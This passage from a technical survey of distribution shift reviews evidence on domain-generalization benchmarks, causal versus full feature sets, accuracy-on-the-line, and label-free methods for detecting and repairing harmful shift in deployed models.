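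No method beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average. With target data, IRM was slightly ahead, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it was 1.8 points behind.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on all four datasets where they made the comparison, by 0.8 to 2 points. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, and add that other methods might gain just as much from the same improvements. So the result shows that many reported advances came from weak comparisons, but not that the methods are useless. A later benchmark, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), draws the same conclusion from DomainBed. It applies a single protocol to nine methods for data that combine several kinds of input, and adds tests with corrupted and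 missing inputs.

Ordinary training in DomainBed included some prevention. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images in the five realistic datasets, and turned about a tenth of them grey. They describe this as a way of removing features, because a model trained on randomly recoloured objects learns to rely less on colour. This approach requires knowing beforehand that colour doesn't matter for the task.

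### Choosing settings without target data

On Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy was 70.2% with settings chosen on target data and 51.8% with settings chosen on held-out training data. Both figures are averages over three tests, one for each hidden environment, and the tests differ greatly. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports them separately, with settings chosen on held-out training data.

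| Colour agrees with label in hidden environment | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| 80% | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.2 |

Ordinary training does well in the first two tests because the training data then includes the environment with the reversed link. For example, when the 80% environment is hidden, colour matches the label for 90% of examples in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the pooled data, colour matches the label half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label and the network learns the shapes instead.

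The last row shows results on the test that Arjovsky and colleagues designed, where IRM originally scored 66.9%. In these results, IRM did no better than ordinary training, and none of the 14 methods that Li and colleagues ran exceeded 10.5%. The main reason is how the settings were chosen. In held-out data from the two training environments, colour predicts the label better than shape does. A developer who picks the version of IRM with the highest held-out accuracy will therefore pick one whose penalty is too weak to stop it from using colour.

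Holding out a whole environment for tuning doesn't solve the problem. Colored MNIST has only three environments, so using one for testing and another for tuning leaves only one for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without target data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the target can also leak in through pretraining, when a network has already learned from similar pictures.

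Li and colleagues developed a way to choose settings that uses only the training environments:

1. Train a network to guess which environment an image came from, given its label. On Colored MNIST the environments differ only in how colour goes with the label, so the network has to learn to represent colour.
2. For each held-out image, find another that looks similar to this network but has the opposite label. A red digit labelled 1 gets a red partner labelled 0.
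3. Choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on these pairs, where colour no longer predicts the label.

They also tried pairing the training images in the same way. The table gives percentage accuracies in the reversed environment.

| Method | No pairing | Pairs for choosing settings | Pairs for training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0 | 30.7 | 69.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 40.1 | 67.6 |
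| V-REx | 10.2 | 49.9 | 68.3 |

The invariance methods do better in the middle column, though their results there varied by about five points between runs. In the last column, ordinary training does as well as either of them, because the pairs have already removed the link between colour and label from the data, leaving little for an invariance penalty to correct. The training environments contained enough information to avoid the failure, but the standard way of choosing settings discarded it. Pairing would not have worked if colour had been equally misleading in both environments, because colour would not then have helped tell them apart.

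### New kinds of input and changed links

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in the six DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the pictures look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labeled "dog". *OoD Bench* (2022) calls this diversity shift. It calls cases like Colored MNIST, where the link between a cue and the label changes, correlation shift.

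The two call for different remedies. Li and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on the source data for two large pretrained image models, CLIP and EVA, and compared them with a smaller network trained in the ordinary way. They used Colored MNIST and a set of portraits in which the model has to recognise beards, with hats as a misleading cue. The table gives average percentage accuracies in hidden environments.

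| Model | Colored MNIST | Beards and hats | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, ordinary training | 51.5 | 52.0 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| CLIP, largest version tested | 52.5 | 53.8 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
| EVA, one billion parameters | 51.3 | 53.6 | 98.7 | 90.7 |
| Smaller network, paired images | 71.2 | 66.1 | 84.8 | 65.7 |

Pretraining nearly solved PACS and greatly improved accuracy on Office-Home, which consists of pictures of everyday objects in different styles, but it barely helped where a link reversed. Using the paired images greatly improved accuracy on the reversed links and slightly lowered it on the other two datasets. These results come from 2022 models and artificial reversals, but newer models should have the same problem. A better representation makes both the beard and the hat easier to recognise, and a classifier trained on data where hats predict beards will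 still use the hat.

Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the mixed record of invariance methods. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, a few simple cues change strongly between groups or environments, which makes them easy to identify. In DomainBed's more realistic datasets, the changes are subtle and involve many features at once. Real data may contain both changed correlations and new kinds of input. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that measurements of both in a later benchmark, NICO++, showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range.

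### Causal features in 16 tabular tasks

Causal features are easier to test in tables of personal data than in photographs, because each column has a meaning and researchers can look up what the medical or social science literature knows about it. Nastl and Hardt used 16 tasks of this kind, covering health, employment, education, benefits and voting. They sorted the features into groups before training anything:

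- A causal feature almost certainly influences the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it.
- An arguably causal feature is either causal in this strict sense, or influences the outcome but may also be influenced by it, or plausibly influences the outcome without this being certain.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue.

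In the diabetes task, obesity is only arguably causal. It raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Diet, exercise and drinking are also only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have good reason to change these habits. Few features count as causal under the strict definition, as the table shows.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
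|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. They tried 50 settings for each method and kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. In the main experiments, they trained about 42,000 models.

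Models using all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the source and the new environment, allowing for statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the strictly causal ones came last. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everybody.

Using only causal features generally didn't reduce the drop in accuracy in the new environment. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features in only one, death in hospital, where the model predicted the majority outcome. The drop with arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop with all features in 15 tasks.

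The results for anti-causal features, which were present in five tasks, are harder to explain. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. A feature that is useless alone can still help when combined with others, as aspirin use did in the lung cancer example by helping a doctor interpret the absence of pain.

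Methods that look for causes or invariance in the data did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM, REx and three related methods, and none of these beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. Another search algorithm returned causes in four of 14 tasks, but for unemployment it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause of it.

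### How far the result reaches

Nastl and Hardt may have sorted some features wrongly, so they tested how much their results depended on each decision. They removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and drew 500 random sets of features for each task. These tests took another 468,000 models. They also repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. Under ordinary accuracy, a model that never predicts diabetes is right more than 80% of the time, because most people don't have it. None of these checks changed the conclusion.

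The one exception was ASSISTments, a task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Some smaller sets of features beat the full set, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is clearly a cause of success or failure, so a developer should have dropped a causal feature. Nastl and Hardt could not explain why leaving it out helped.

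They write that their findings don't contradict the worst-case guarantee for causal features, but that real tabular data rarely meet its assumptions. They accept that causal methods may work better on other datasets, but argue that advocates of these methods now need to produce such datasets.

They add that social scientists would find the result unsurprising, because a cause can have different effects in different places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less so in California.

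Part of the disappointing performance must come from missing causes, because five features out of 7,491 cannot include everything that influences whether a patient dies. The arguably causal group includes more of the causes, and its accuracy was closer to the full model's.

The study also tests a stricter rule than many advocates of prevention would follow. Using only causes discards even the stable effects of the outcome, which graph surgery keeps. The random feature sets come closer to testing the milder rule of dropping only unstable features, since some of them will have left out unstable features and kept stable ones. But 25 features have about 33 million subsets, and a sample of 500 covers a negligible share of the subsets of 7,491 features. The results are strong evidence against using only known causes, but weaker evidence against dropping a few features that there is good reason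 to distrust.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest why the full models may have succeeded. If each environment is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, as under covariate shift, but not if they also depend on the outcome. Suppose a patient has a 60% risk of a disease, so the best guess is that he has it. If healthy people count three times as much in the new environment, the risk for the same features is 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.4) = 33%, and the best guess changes. The explanation therefore implies that the relation between features and outcome didn't change much in these 16 tasks.

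### Accuracy on the line

Comparisons of many models also provide evidence for ordinary training. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) trained several hundred different networks on the same data and plotted each one's accuracy in the source against its accuracy in the target. The points tended to lie close to a rising line. This pattern appeared for variants of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for satellite images and pictures of wildlife.

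The line is straight only after a transformation. Each accuracy is replaced by Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This spreads out differences near 100%. A set of models is on the line if

Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy)

with the same number a for all of them. If a is positive, a developer can improve a model's accuracy in the target simply by improving it in the source. Many researchers took the pattern as a sign that spurious correlations are rarely a problem in practice, because a model that relied on them would gain accuracy in the source and lose it in the target.

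That inference assumes that the target breaks the misleading link badly enough to show. A simplified version of the hospital example from the last section shows roughly how badly that is. A stable feature S averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones. In the source, an unstable feature U averages 2 in sick patients and −2 in healthy ones. Given the patient's condition, the two features are independent and each has variance 1. Half the patients are sick. The best source model uses the score S + 2U. If, in the target, U averages m in sick patients and −m in healthy ones, this model's accuracy there is Φ((1 + 2m)/√5).

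| Average of U in sick patients | Accuracy with S and U | Accuracy with S alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in the source) | 99% | 84% |
| 1 | 91% | 84% |
| 0.62 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 67% | 84% |
| −2 | 9% | 84% |

If U loses half its strength, the model that uses it still performs better, and a plot of the two models would show a rising line. The line slopes downward only after U has lost more than two-thirds of its strength. U is spurious in every row below the first, in the sense that its link to the disease has weakened, but a benchmark built on the second row would favour ordinary training.

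### Benchmarks that cannot show the failure

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) criticize the benchmarks on these grounds in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well in the target. Such a benchmark can't measure the benefit of removing spurious correlations, because removing them doesn't help there. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlations in a suitable benchmark must either reverse in the target or become much weaker relative to the noise, as in the last two rows of the table.

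Salaudeen and colleagues proved that a benchmark that meets their conditions should not show a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on the training distribution and their accuracy on the shifted one. They checked the datasets in DomainBed and in WILDS, a collection of ten tasks with real shifts, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. Most showed this correlation, so they were misspecified by this standard.

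Diagnosing collapsed lungs is one medical case that does meet the conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to do this from X-rays in which many of the patients already had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube as treatment, after diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will do well on any collection of old X-rays, including one from another hospital that treats patients the same way, but it will fail on the undiagnosed patients who need it.

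Salaudeen and colleagues advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without the line and not to average results over several datasets, since averaging can hide the result from one informative dataset among many uninformative ones. In DomainBed, for example, with settings chosen on target data, IRM led by nearly 12 points on Colored MNIST but by only 0.3 points in the overall average.

By their argument, a rising line shows that a benchmark is unsuitable, but the lack of one doesn't show that it is suitable. Sanyal and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that noisy labels and irrelevant features can also reverse the slope. To memorise wrong labels, a network has to use irrelevant details, which does little harm until those details change. The remedy in that case is cleaner data or less memorising, and invariance across environments may not help.

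If researchers keep only the benchmarks on which ordinary training fails, they can compare prevention methods well, but it would be circular to use those benchmarks to estimate how often prevention is necessary.

The problem extends to language. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether tests on unfamiliar datasets would reveal shortcuts that earlier work had documented in question-answering models. Some of these tests were less informative than an ordinary test on held-out training data, partly because the supposedly unfamiliar datasets often contained the same shortcuts as the training data.

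### Subsets where better models do worse

A rising line for a whole dataset can conceal a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such parts:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data and measure each one's accuracy there.
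2. Record which target examples each model gets right.
3. For a chosen number of examples, search for the subset on which accuracy is most negatively correlated with accuracy in the source. The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

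| Dataset | Models | Target examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday photographs | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
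| Terra Incognita, wild animals | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the whole set of X-rays and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. A model can do worse than another on three-quarters of the data and still do better overall. Suppose one model is right on 72% of the large part and 60% of the small part, and a second is right on 70% and 90%. The second model's overall accuracy is 75%, compared with 69% for the first.

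The subsets are not simply collections of hard cases. The correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, and random subsets had about the same positive correlation as the full set. The result held, though more weakly, when Salaudeen and colleagues searched with one family of networks and checked with another. In Terra Incognita, typical selected pictures showed an animal partly hidden or filmed in infrared, while typical excluded ones showed a bobcat in the centre of the frame by daylight. Among the X-rays, 68% of patients in the selected subset had certain conditions of the lining of the lung, compared with 61% in the full set.

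The large shares in the table may overstate how often better models do worse. Adding examples on which all models are equally accurate barely changes a correlation, so a subset of 55,000 may consist mostly of such examples, with a much smaller core on which better models do worse. The 77% figure is therefore not the share of patients whom a better model would harm.

Wrong labels could account for part of the core. If a picture of a fox is labeled "dog", a more accurate model is more likely to answer "fox" and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their check on the most misclassified examples rules out label noise. But that check covers only pictures that nearly every model gets wrong, and a weak model's answer will sometimes match a wrong label.

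When they tested general models that match pictures to text, with no training on the source data, the correlations on the selected subsets were again positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. Either neither the source nor the selected pictures were training data for these models in the usual sense, or both were, which is possible because most of the datasets are public.

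Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that an average over a target environment can hide a group of cases for which the more accurate model is the worse choice. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* suggests that a hospital which finds such a group can use it to improve the model for its own patients. However, OODSelect requires labelled target data and hundreds of trained models to find one, so it is more suited to building better benchmarks than to everyday use.

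### Auditing a model trained on everything

A developer can take a middle course between using every feature and using only causes by training on everything and then looking for features that seem unreliable. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this, which divides the variation in the trained model's sensitivity to a feature across environments by its average sensitivity to that feature. The sensitivity should be nearly constant for a stable feature but change with the shift for a spurious one. Dividing by the average means that the statistic can flag a feature even if the model gives it little weight.

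In a linear system, the statistic identifies the spurious features exactly if only their distributions shift. Many real datasets violate this condition. If one hospital has older patients than another, age will look spurious even though it is a cause of the disease. The method also assumes that all the spurious features shift by the same amount. *From Training to Deployment* recommends first checking whether the shift is mainly in the suspect features, and using the method alongside IRM because each can detect features that the other misses.

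Such an audit would avoid the heavy losses that Nastl and Hardt found with strictly causal features, because the developer has to justify removing each feature rather than including it. Even if the audit had flagged the tested skill in the ASSISTments task, it would have done so for the wrong reason, because the theory behind the statistic treats causal features as stable.

### What the tests measure

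The results that favour ordinary training and the results that critics cite mostly measure different things. DomainBed and the 16 tabular tasks measure average accuracy under whatever shifts the available data contained, while Colored MNIST and OODSelect measure how a model performs where a misleading correlation fails. Both sets of results can be right. To act on them, a developer also needs an estimate of how often such correlations fail in use.

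Even on Colored MNIST, the answer depends on that estimate. Predictions from colour alone are right 85% of the time in training and 10% after the reversal, while predictions from shape are right at most 75% of the time in both. Colour therefore gives higher average accuracy unless its link to the label reverses in more than about 13% of deployments.

Nastl and Hardt's study comes closest to measuring how often real shifts break these correlations, since its shifts are natural. Causal features never came out ahead in its 16 tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of deployments, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with causal features coming out ahead in up to 17% of deployments. The tasks are also not a random sample. The diabetes task, for example, splits a single health survey by race, so people in every environment answered the same kind of questionnaire.

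Splitting one dataset by race or region will also rarely reproduce the changes in test ordering, diagnosis codes and software that caused the hospital failures described earlier. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest that causal methods may help predict deaths in hospital when the record-keeping software changes, and pneumonia deaths among patients outside the hospital, who have not received the care that made asthma look protective.

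## Can harmful shift be recognised and repaired without labels?

Benchmarks give only a rough idea of how often the correlations a model relies on will stop holding, so a hospital has to monitor for this itself. The surest way is to compare the model's predictions with labels (the true outcomes), but these may arrive late or never. Many monitoring methods therefore use only the model's inputs and predictions.

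Such methods have a basic limit. Suppose a model warns of bacterial sepsis whenever a patient has a fever, and sepsis never occurs without one. The model could end up in either of these hospitals:

- In hospital A, 30% of patients have a fever, and 80% of those have sepsis.
- In hospital B, 30% of patients have a fever, and 10% of those have sepsis.

The model raises the same number of alerts in hospitals A and B, but it is wrong about 6% of patients in A and 27% in B. Without labels, the two hospitals produce identical data, so a test for harmful shift must sound an alarm equally often in both.

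### What unlabelled data leave open

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the full source distribution and the full distribution of target inputs isn't enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target. The developer also needs an assumption about the shift that leaves only one possible P(Y | X). Anyone who knew P(Y | X) could also write down the best classifier, so estimating a model's accuracy is in general as hard as solving the task.

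Different assumptions can give different answers from the same data. In the earlier pneumonia example, the classifier had an error of 11% and flagged 17% of patients in the source data. In January it flagged 24%. If only the prevalence of pneumonia has changed, the new error is 12.0%. If instead flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to have pneumonia as before, the new error is 14.5%. A hospital that tolerates a rise in error of up to two percentage points should ignore the shift in the first case and act in the second, but it can't tell them apart from the share of flagged patients, which is 24% in both.

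Repair has a similar limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even if P(Y | X) stays fixed, as covariate shift assumes, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn the target task without target labels. The inputs must also be similar in the two environments, and some classifier under consideration must do well in both. The paper constructs two tasks that look the same in the available data, but reweighting the old records greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of it can be unlabelled target data, which is cheap to collect.

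Unlabelled target data also can't show which features are stable, according to *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024). For example, in the test environment of Colored MNIST, the task with misleadingly coloured digits, shape gives the right label 75% of the time and colour 10%. In a hypothetical environment where shape is right 25% of the time and colour 90%, the images would look the same, and shape and colour would still agree on 30% of them. A monitor could easily detect that the agreement had fallen, but not which cue had failed.

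*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that collecting more inputs gives a more precise picture of the inputs but no information about which of the possible labelling rules produced the outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this by altering the outcomes while keeping the inputs the same, and none of its label-free indicators changed.

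Label-free error estimates can still work well for some kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues propose a method based on the model's confidence. If a model is wrong on 10% of held-out source cases, they find the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, say 0.6. If 18% of new cases fall below 0.6, they estimate the new error at 18%. Across several image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method would give the same error estimate for hospitals A and B.

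### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions

Many detectors judge single inputs by the model's confidence, or by how far the input's learned features lie from those seen in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures whether an input comes from a new distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two, but has no reason to learn what sets aeroplanes apart from both. It may therefore confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane shares one of the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

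They tested this by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. A standard distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

The problem persisted in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues set the cutoff so that a detector would accept 95% of familiar images. At that cutoff, detectors based on the model's outputs also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images, averaged over 14 models and several test sets. They also rejected some familiar photographs that contain several objects. Such a photograph has more than one correct label, so the model's prediction is rightly uncertain and looks much like its prediction for an unfamiliar image.

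To find out how much of the failure was avoidable, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier on the network's features, using labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images that no real monitor would have. Even this classifier made mistakes on the harder datasets, so the features lacked some of the information needed. Other information was present but hard to use. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

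The usual remedies helped only in part:

- **Scale.** Larger models trained on more data had better features, but slowly. The largest, trained on images from across the internet, still had an error of over 5% that no detector using its features could avoid.
- **Outlier training.** Training a network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most benchmarks. It also lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%, and those are images a model should handle.
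- **An extra class for everything else.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen" things, correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Most of this evidence concerns objects from new categories, for which none of the model's available answers is right. With other kinds of input, a failure to flag may be harmless. In one language test, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag over 95% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task, so the model may well have answered many of them correctly.

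In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) agree that no detector is best everywhere, but find that which ones work well depends predictably on how a network arranges its features. They use eight measurements of that arrangement to recommend a shortlist of detectors, without needing unfamiliar data from the network in question. The best choice on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between always using the strongest single detector and using the best one available. This is only a partial solution, because a better choice of detector can't supply information that the features lack.

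### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to look for signs that a shift is harmful, rather than signs that the data are unfamiliar. Many different models can fit the same training data equally well. If they make the same predictions for new patients, the training data probably determine those predictions, but if their predictions differ, some of the models must be wrong, and the deployed model may be one of them.

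*Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) presents a test called Detectron, which trains extra classifiers to match the deployed model on the training data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the new data. Blacking out the corners of handwritten digit images is a harmless shift because classifiers don't use the corners. In heart disease records, by contrast, each variable looked similar in the source and target hospitals, yet a classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.42.

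The result depends on which classifiers the developer allows. Very flexible classifiers can disagree on cases that differ only slightly from the training data, while very simple ones may be unable to disagree on any case.

Detectron needs the training data and has to train new classifiers for every check. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M:

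1. Train a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The deployed model uses the average.
2. Take a batch of held-out source cases and draw many alternative sets of predictions from that range. Record the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the deployed model. Repeat this for many batches.
3. In use, calculate the same figure for each batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the figures from step 2.

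If nothing has shifted, each batch then has about a 10% chance of a false alarm. For shifted data, Nguyen and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the method that searches every model with a low enough source error. They assume a yes-or-no task in which the true labelling rule hasn't changed. They call a shift harmless if none of those models disagrees with the deployed one more often on target data than on source data. Under such a shift, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen limit by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training records grows.

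A shift can be harmless in the ordinary sense without meeting that definition. The deployed model may happen to be right about a new kind of patient while other equally good models are wrong. Disagreement then rises even though accuracy doesn't fall, and the guarantee doesn't protect against the resulting false alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap with a lemma, but its condition can't hold for any real shift. They assume that the probability of any event differs by at most κ between source and target. The lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's source error. But disagreement is an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The reverse direction does hold. If the true rule is among the models considered, any rise in the deployed model's error makes more disagreement possible.

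The method can also miss harm. If the other models could disagree with the deployed one at least as much on the source data as on the new data, the chance of detection is no better than roughly the false-alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects. This failure is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

The table gives the percentage of harmful shifts detected from batches of 10 and 50 unlabelled cases. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of a standard set of photographs, and the tissue slides come from a new hospital.

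| Method | Heart disease, 10 / 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Tissue slides, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on the classifier's outputs | 13 / 46 | 7 / 12 | 16 / 87 |
| Detectron | 24 / 82 | 37 / 83 | 97 / 96 |
| D3M | 38 / 69 | 40 / 74 | 89 / 99 |

Both disagreement methods did much better than the two-sample test, especially with small batches. D3M's results on heart disease varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. The comparison may also favour D3M, because its false-alarm limit was 10%, while Detectron's 83% on CIFAR-10.1 matches a result that Ginsberg obtained with a limit of 5%.

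Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on data from before 2018 and monitored it over later half-years, when its accuracy hardly changed. D3M raised few alarms, and fewer than the methods they compared it with. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell and every method detected the shift. Neither test involved a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes like the one at hospitals A and B. A monitor of this kind can't detect such a change if the inputs stay the same.

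### A few labels and many predictions

A small number of true labels removes the need for assumptions about the shift. In the prediction-powered method described earlier, Zhang and colleagues combine these labels with labels from a second model. They estimate the deployed model's error at each time step as

η · (error on unlabelled cases, judged by machine labels) + (true error on labelled cases) − η · (error on labelled cases, judged by machine labels).

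For instance, suppose the error estimated from machine labels is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 13% on the labelled ones, but the true error on the labelled cases is 20%. The machine labels understate the error on the labelled cases by seven points, so with η = 1 the method adds seven points to the estimate for the unlabelled cases, giving 12 + (20 − 13) = 19%.

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Its best value is

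η = Cov(true loss, machine loss) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(machine loss)],

for n labelled and N unlabelled cases, where a loss is the deployed model's error on one case according to each kind of label. If the machine labels carry no information about the true errors, the covariance is zero and the method uses only the true labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from earlier time steps, because choosing it from the current data could bias the result.

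The limit on false alarms holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases. A hospital that looked up outcomes only for patients the staff were worried about would get a biased estimate.

A better labelling model shortens the delay somewhat. In the language-model test, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With a fixed η of 1, the averages were 528 and 461. The main limit on speed is still the supply of true labels, since there was only one at each step.

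### When adaptation helps and when it harms

Test-time adaptation is meant to repair a model without waiting for labels. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested it on small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They compared Tent, which makes a network's predictions more confident, with the simpler method of recalculating the network's internal means and standard deviations. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

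| Severity | No adaptation | Recalculation only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

The gains were largest where the original network did worst. On the hardest condition, Tent raised accuracy from 27% to 67%. But it did worse than no adaptation in 6 of the 75 conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog or contrast where the network was already at least 90% accurate. These losses were small, such as 1.1 points on slightly brightened images. EATA, the variant of Tent that ignores uncertain inputs, differed from recalculation alone by only 0.09 points on average, so its safeguards seem to have blocked almost all the learning in this test.

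A greater danger is collapse, where a network confidently gives the same answer to every input. Tent can cause this because it lowers the uncertainty of predictions, and a collapsed network has no uncertainty. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over a stream of 256 batches, but they tested one network on one dataset. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes standard benchmarks as unsuitable for judging long-term stability and uses longer streams of changing corruptions, on which models are very prone to collapse.

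Results can be uneven in larger tests. In one comparison in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), Tent's accuracy was 69.8% on brightened photographs but 1.5% on foggy ones, where EATA reached 45.6%. The paper proposes storing an example for each class, reclassifying the examples regularly, and resetting the model if too many of them end up in one class. This check needs no labels and would catch a model that gives every input the same answer, but not one that makes varied mistakes.

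Without labels, a developer also has no good way to choose the settings. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers outlining structures in medical images, reports that results depend heavily on the learning rate, the number of updates and how much of the network may change. Developers can use the model's confidence to choose settings instead, but confidence fluctuated so much under shift that performance was unstable across medical centres. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists collapse and the automatic choice of settings as open problems.

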